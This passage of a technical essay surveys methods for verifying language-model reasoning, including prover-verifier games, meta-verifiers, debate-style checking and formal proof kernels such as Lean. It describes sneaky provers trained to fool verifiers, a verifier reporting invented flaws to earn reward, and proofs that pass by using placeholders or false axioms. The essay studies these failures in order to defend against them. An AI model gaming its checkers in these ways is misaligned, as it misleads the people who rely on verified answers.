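Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, brought the game to language models. Their reasoner plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect ones that do. They prove a theorem like the one above, and the argument for soundness is short:

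1. Some verifier in the class scores every solution correctly, so the verifier can avoid all errors whatever the reasoner does.
2. In equilibrium, the verifier therefore makes no errors on the solutions that the reasoner actually writes in either role.
3. Suppose it would still accept some wrong solution z to a problem x. The sneaky reasoner could then earn more by writing z.
4. In equilibrium the reasoner has no better option, so there is no such z.

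Step 1 again assumes realizability. Step 2 covers only problems that training can produce, so the guarantee applies to problems from a distribution, as it did for trustable verifiers. Step 3 requires a reasoner that can write any solution and will find z if it exists. A real language model can miss z during training, and a different model, or the same model with more tries, can find it later.

In this theorem, "correct" means that the final answer matches the answer key. A verifier can therefore be sound in this sense and still accept a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number. Under the step-by-step definition, that would be a false acceptance.

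### What a few rounds of training achieve

Kirchner and colleagues note that they have no formal guarantee of reaching an equilibrium efficiently when the players are neural networks. They trained in rounds on grade-school word problems. Each round starts with a fresh verifier, which learns from solutions by the original reasoner and the reasoners of all earlier rounds. A fresh reasoner then trains against that verifier. The verifier's training data therefore include faulty solutions that reasoners produced when trained against earlier verifiers, much as in DAgger.

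Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new sneaky reasoners against each one for up to 8,000 steps, using three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the reasoner's computing power, no attack succeeded after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks still worked until late in the five rounds. A verifier as large as the reasoner did not become more robust over the rounds. They suspect that a sneaky reasoner can more easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, though they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

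An attack that fails after 8,000 steps shows that the verifier's faults have become hard to find, but some may remain. Kirchner and colleagues say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky reasoner. Making faults hard to find may be enough against a retry loop of a few hundred tries, but it only postpones the problem if a reasoner trains against the verifier indefinitely.

Training for checkability also made the helpful reasoner less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a reasoner trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee divide the job between a solver, which is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. In their experiment with smaller models, the solver alone got 57.0%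 of test problems right, the solver and translator together got 56.9%, and a single reasoner trained in roughly the older way got 22.3%.

The translator is supposed to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, as it is on about 43% of problems. Kim and Lee therefore penalise the translator for sounding convincing in those cases. They show only two rounds of training, and the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first.

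### Longer conversations

In the games so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Equilibria in Anil and colleagues' version correspond to sound verifiers, but Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this correspondence can fail when some restrictions on the players are relaxed. They restore it with a game in which the prover and verifier exchange several messages and the verifier tries to minimise its worst-case error over all inputs instead of its average error. In this game, a pair of strategies is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium.

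The difficulty is then in limiting worst-case error. Ordinary training lowers average error on a sample, and the worst input may not be in the sample. Hammond and Adam-Day say training could still work if the problem is regular enough for errors on the sample to indicate the worst error elsewhere, or if an adversary can supply any input during training. A developer usually can't confirm the first condition, and the second requires a search as thorough as the one the verifier will later face.

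Their larger experiment used Python programs, half of them with a small bug inserted, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o argued for the programs and GPT-4o-mini checked them. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. But the lone verifier also became much more accurate when training sometimes replaced its guesses with the true labels, so part of the difference came from how that verifier was trained.

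They estimated worst-case performance by running ten conversations about each test program and counting the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols did better than the lone verifier on this measure too. But ten conversations with one trained prover are a small sample of what a determined reasoner could try. Hammond and Adam-Day say that nobody should take the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

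### Retraining the verifier as the reasoner improves

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a related cycle for full mathematical proofs, but without a prover in the sneaky role. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had experts score a sample of model-written attempts. Complete and rigorous proofs scored 1, sound proofs with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and fundamentally flawed proofs scored 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score.

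At first, the reward depended only on the score, so a verifier could get the full reward on a flawed proof by giving it the right score and reporting a flaw that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to assess whether the reported flaws were real. Adding its assessment to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

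Shao and colleagues then trained the reasoner to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. As it improved, it produced flawed proofs that the verifier could miss on a single reading. A fixed training set lacks such examples, and they used them to retrain the verifier. Experts labeled the proofs at first, but the last two rounds used no expert labels. Instead, the verifier read each proof many times. If enough readings found flaws that the meta-verifier confirmed, the proof received the lowest score reported. If no reading found a real flaw, it received a 1. The rest went to experts or were thrown out.

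*Verify to Amplify* also trains a verifier on the traces that result from its verdicts, but an oracle supplies the labels. With Shao and colleagues' automatic labels, a proof whose flaw the verifier never detects is labeled 1, which trains the next verifier to accept such proofs. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, which suggests that such undetected flaws were uncommon in the proofs they checked.

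For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and runs the verifier on each one 64 times. In each round it picks the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of the verifier's reports and writes a revision for every pair. It stops after 16 rounds, or as soon as a proof passes all 64 checks. That allows up to 64 + 16 × 512 = 8,256 proofs for one problem.

Whether 64 readings are enough for 8,256 candidates depends on how often one reading misses a flaw. Suppose every candidate is flawed and all readings are independent. If a reading misses the flaw 80% of the time, a flawed proof passes all 64 with probability 0.8⁶⁴, or about 1 in 1.6 million, and the chance that any of the 8,256 passes is about 0.5%. If a reading misses it 90% of the time, a flawed proof passes with probability 0.12%, and at least one of the 8,256 almost certainly will. Requiring a proof to pass every reading can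 also reject correct proofs. If each reading has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a flaw in a correct proof, the proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time.

Expert graders found that the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems all passed every reading, and on the other problems it typically found the real flaws in its own work.

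These results show that the verifier can recognise correct proofs at this level. They provide much less evidence about false acceptances, because only four of the 24 problems were left without a full solution. Even if the verifier had caught the flaws in all four, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The paper's graphs of improvement through repeated revision are weaker evidence than the contest results, because the final verifier did the grading and the reasoner had been trained to score well with verifiers from the same series.

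### Deliberation without training

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, keep the conversation but don't train the models. One ready-made model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The method treats an answer as reliable if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it.

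On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, this worked well. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checking, 77% of answers counted as reliable. Of those, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects, the outcome depended on the pair of models:

| Defending model and checking model | Right, among "reliable" answers | Difference from the other answers |
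|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | −7.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | +4.3 points |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | +27.9 points |

For the weakest pair, accepted answers were more likely to be wrong than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. Both models change from row to row, so the table can't separate the effect of a weak checker from that of a weak defender. Even the strongest pair failed in one subject, engineering, where accepted answers were right 31.2% of the time and the others 55.6%, although there were only 25 engineering questions.

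Their figures also imply how a retry loop would perform. The strongest pair accepted, without changes, about 67% of right answers and 39% of wrong ones. If those rates held for a question that the defending model gets right one time in ten, then by the acceptance formula about 84% of accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 90% of first answers. Retrying until acceptance would therefore help very little. The weakest pair accepted about 23% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones. At those rates, retrying until acceptance would give worse results than keeping the first answer.

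Sedoc and colleagues suggest restarting the conversation until an answer passes, but warn that this would make the verdict too optimistic. They also assume that the defender argues honestly for its best answer. A model that chose its arguments to suit the checker could defeat the method.

### A verifier nobody has to train

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead train only the reasoner. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound for every input and every prover. The reasoner learns to produce answers with proofs that this verifier accepts.

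Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. To show that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, the reasoner supplies two whole numbers, −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 48 and 18 and that (−1) × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 must divide this sum, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6. No pair of whole numbers passes these checks for a wrong answer. An answer of 12 fails because 12 doesn't divide 18. An answer of 3 fails because every sum of multiples of 48 and 18 is a multiple of 6, so no pair gives 3.

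A small model with 6.3 million parameters learned to give the right divisor on about 99% of inputs, but after training on examples of accepted proofs, it proved its answer on only 60.3%. Further training, with the verifier's acceptance as the reward, raised this to 78.3%. Showing the model intermediate steps of the calculation during training worked best, and it then proved its answer on 96.0% of inputs.

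The remaining errors are all harmless. On the other 4% of inputs, the verifier outputs NO, often to a correct answer, and the reasoner can retry any number of times. Training against this verifier also can't produce the reward hacking seen with learned verifiers, because the reasoner earns the reward only by giving a correct answer and proving it. However, each kind of question needs its own verifier, and somebody has to know how to write one. Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and left a single model that can satisfy many verifiers to future work.

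### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof checker is a single hand-written verifier that works for many questions. The user states a claim in a precise formal language, and the checker decides whether a proposed proof follows from the rules of logic and a short list of axioms. Amit and colleagues note that models that write proofs for checkers such as Lean and Coq fit their definition, but models that write proofs in ordinary prose do not.

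In Lean, search programs, automated tactics and language models can all help to find a proof. Whatever they produce goes to the kernel, a comparatively small program that checks every inference against the rules. A mistake in the search software can waste time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. The kernel is like a verifier for the four-state puzzle that somebody wrote directly from the rules, rather than one trained to infer them from traces.

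So f, the chance of accepting a faulty try, is zero for every proof that anyone could submit. In the earlier example, the reasoner was right 1% of the time and the learned verifier accepted 2% of faulty traces, so 100 tries gave a correct trace 31% of the time and a faulty one 64% of the time. With f = 0 and every correct proof accepted, 100 tries give a correct proof 63% of the time and no accepted proof the rest of the time.

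Distribution shift also stops mattering. The developer can show the reasoner every error message, let it remember what passed on other problems, and train it on the kernel's verdicts for as long as needed. The trade-offs of withholding feedback don't apply, because the kernel has no fault for the feedback to reveal.

The critical flaw in Aletheia's FirstProof work was a rule applied without its finiteness conditions. In a formal library, those conditions are part of the theorem, so the kernel would have rejected the step until the reasoner proved them.

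A formal proof establishes the claim, but a prose solution that uses a different method may still contain a mistake. A formal proof also has to spell out steps that a mathematician would skip, so the reasoner's chance of success per try can be much lower than in prose. Unlimited safe retries make up for some of that.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks the formal statement it receives. Somebody still has to translate the original question into that statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is faithful.

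Small conventions can change the meaning of a statement translated directly into Lean. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so its main mathematical library defines the square root of a negative number as 0. In ordinary mathematics, the only solution to √(y − 1) = 0 is y = 1, but in a direct translation every real number y ≤ 1 is a solution. Similarly, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0.

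Contradictory assumptions are worse. If a translation requires x to be at least 5 and also at most −5, no such x exists, and every conclusion about x is provable. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not be evidence about the original question.

A mistranslation can make a claim harder or easier to prove. If the formal statement is false or too strong, the reasoner fails to prove it and the loop returns nothing. If the statement is too weak, the reasoner proves it and the loop returns the proof. Suppose 2% of translations make a problem trivial, and the reasoner proves all of those but only 1% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 problems, it returns 20 proofs of the wrong statement and about 10 of the right one. Every proof is valid, but two-thirds of them don't answer the original question.

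Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems had a similar failure without using a formal language. Most of its technically correct solutions relied on unintended readings of the problems. The kernel would also have accepted formal proofs of the problems as Aletheia misread them.

The danger grows if the loop can change the statement. With one fixed translation per problem, at most 2% of problems in the example end in a proof of the wrong statement, however many proofs the reasoner tries. But if the loop draws a new translation after every failure, a problem that the reasoner can't prove has an 87% chance of getting at least one trivial translation in 100 independent draws. Retrying then has the same effect as with a learned verifier, because it also varies the translation, which is unchecked.

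A developer should therefore fix the formal statement before the reasoner starts searching for a proof, and prevent the reasoner from editing it. A person can then check the statement and its definitions instead of a long proof, which is usually much less work but still requires knowing both the subject and the conventions of the formal library. Trying to prove a contradiction from the assumptions alone is a useful automatic test, but it only detects contradictory assumptions. Using a language model to compare the formal statement with the original puts a learned verifier back into the system, and that verifier can make its own mistakes.

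### Faults in the checker and its surroundings

The guarantee also depends on what the loop counts as a pass. Lean lets a user fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder, which triggers a warning but not an error. A user can also declare new axioms, including false ones. A loop that checks only for errors can therefore accept an incomplete proof or one that relies on a false axiom, and a reasoner trained on that signal has many opportunities to discover this. To prevent this, the loop should have Lean list the axioms that a finished theorem depends on and reject the proof if any are nonstandard.

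The kernel is software and can have bugs. The developers of Coq, now called Rocq, keep a public list of past bugs that could have let someone prove a false statement. One such bug can do more damage than a single fault in a learned verifier, because in ordinary logic a contradiction can be used to prove any statement.

For a fixed version of the kernel, retries can't push the risk of accepting a false theorem above the chance that the kernel has an exploitable bug. If that chance is one in 1,000, the risk can't exceed one in 1,000, however strong the reasoner is or however many times it tries, whereas the bound for a learned verifier grows with every try. A strong reasoner can still bring the risk closer to its ceiling by finding a bug that people's normal proofs would never trigger. Checking the finished proof with a second, independently written kernel helps for the same reason that a separate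 final check helped in the last section. Such kernels exist for Lean, and two teams are less likely to have made the same mistake.

### Where there is no formal language

Many tasks have no formal statement to prove. Balcan and colleagues give this as a reason to learn verifiers, since formal methods don't directly extend to many areas where people use language models. Even for computer programs, a specification can be impractical to formalize. Hammond and Adam-Day consider such tasks, specified partly in ordinary language and partly by what everyone is assumed to know.

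In some tasks, a program can check some parts of the answer and a learned verifier has to judge the rest. For a travel plan, a program can check that the flights don't overlap and that the total stays within the budget. A learned verifier has to judge whether the hotel is close enough to the conference, or whether a connection is too tight for someone travelling with children. If the loop runs both checks, retries can't get an arithmetic mistake past the program, so the reasoner's search for a plan that passes will concentrate on the parts the learned verifier judges. An oracle's labels are also most useful for those parts, whether the developer uses them to keep correcting the verifier during use or to test the finished loop.
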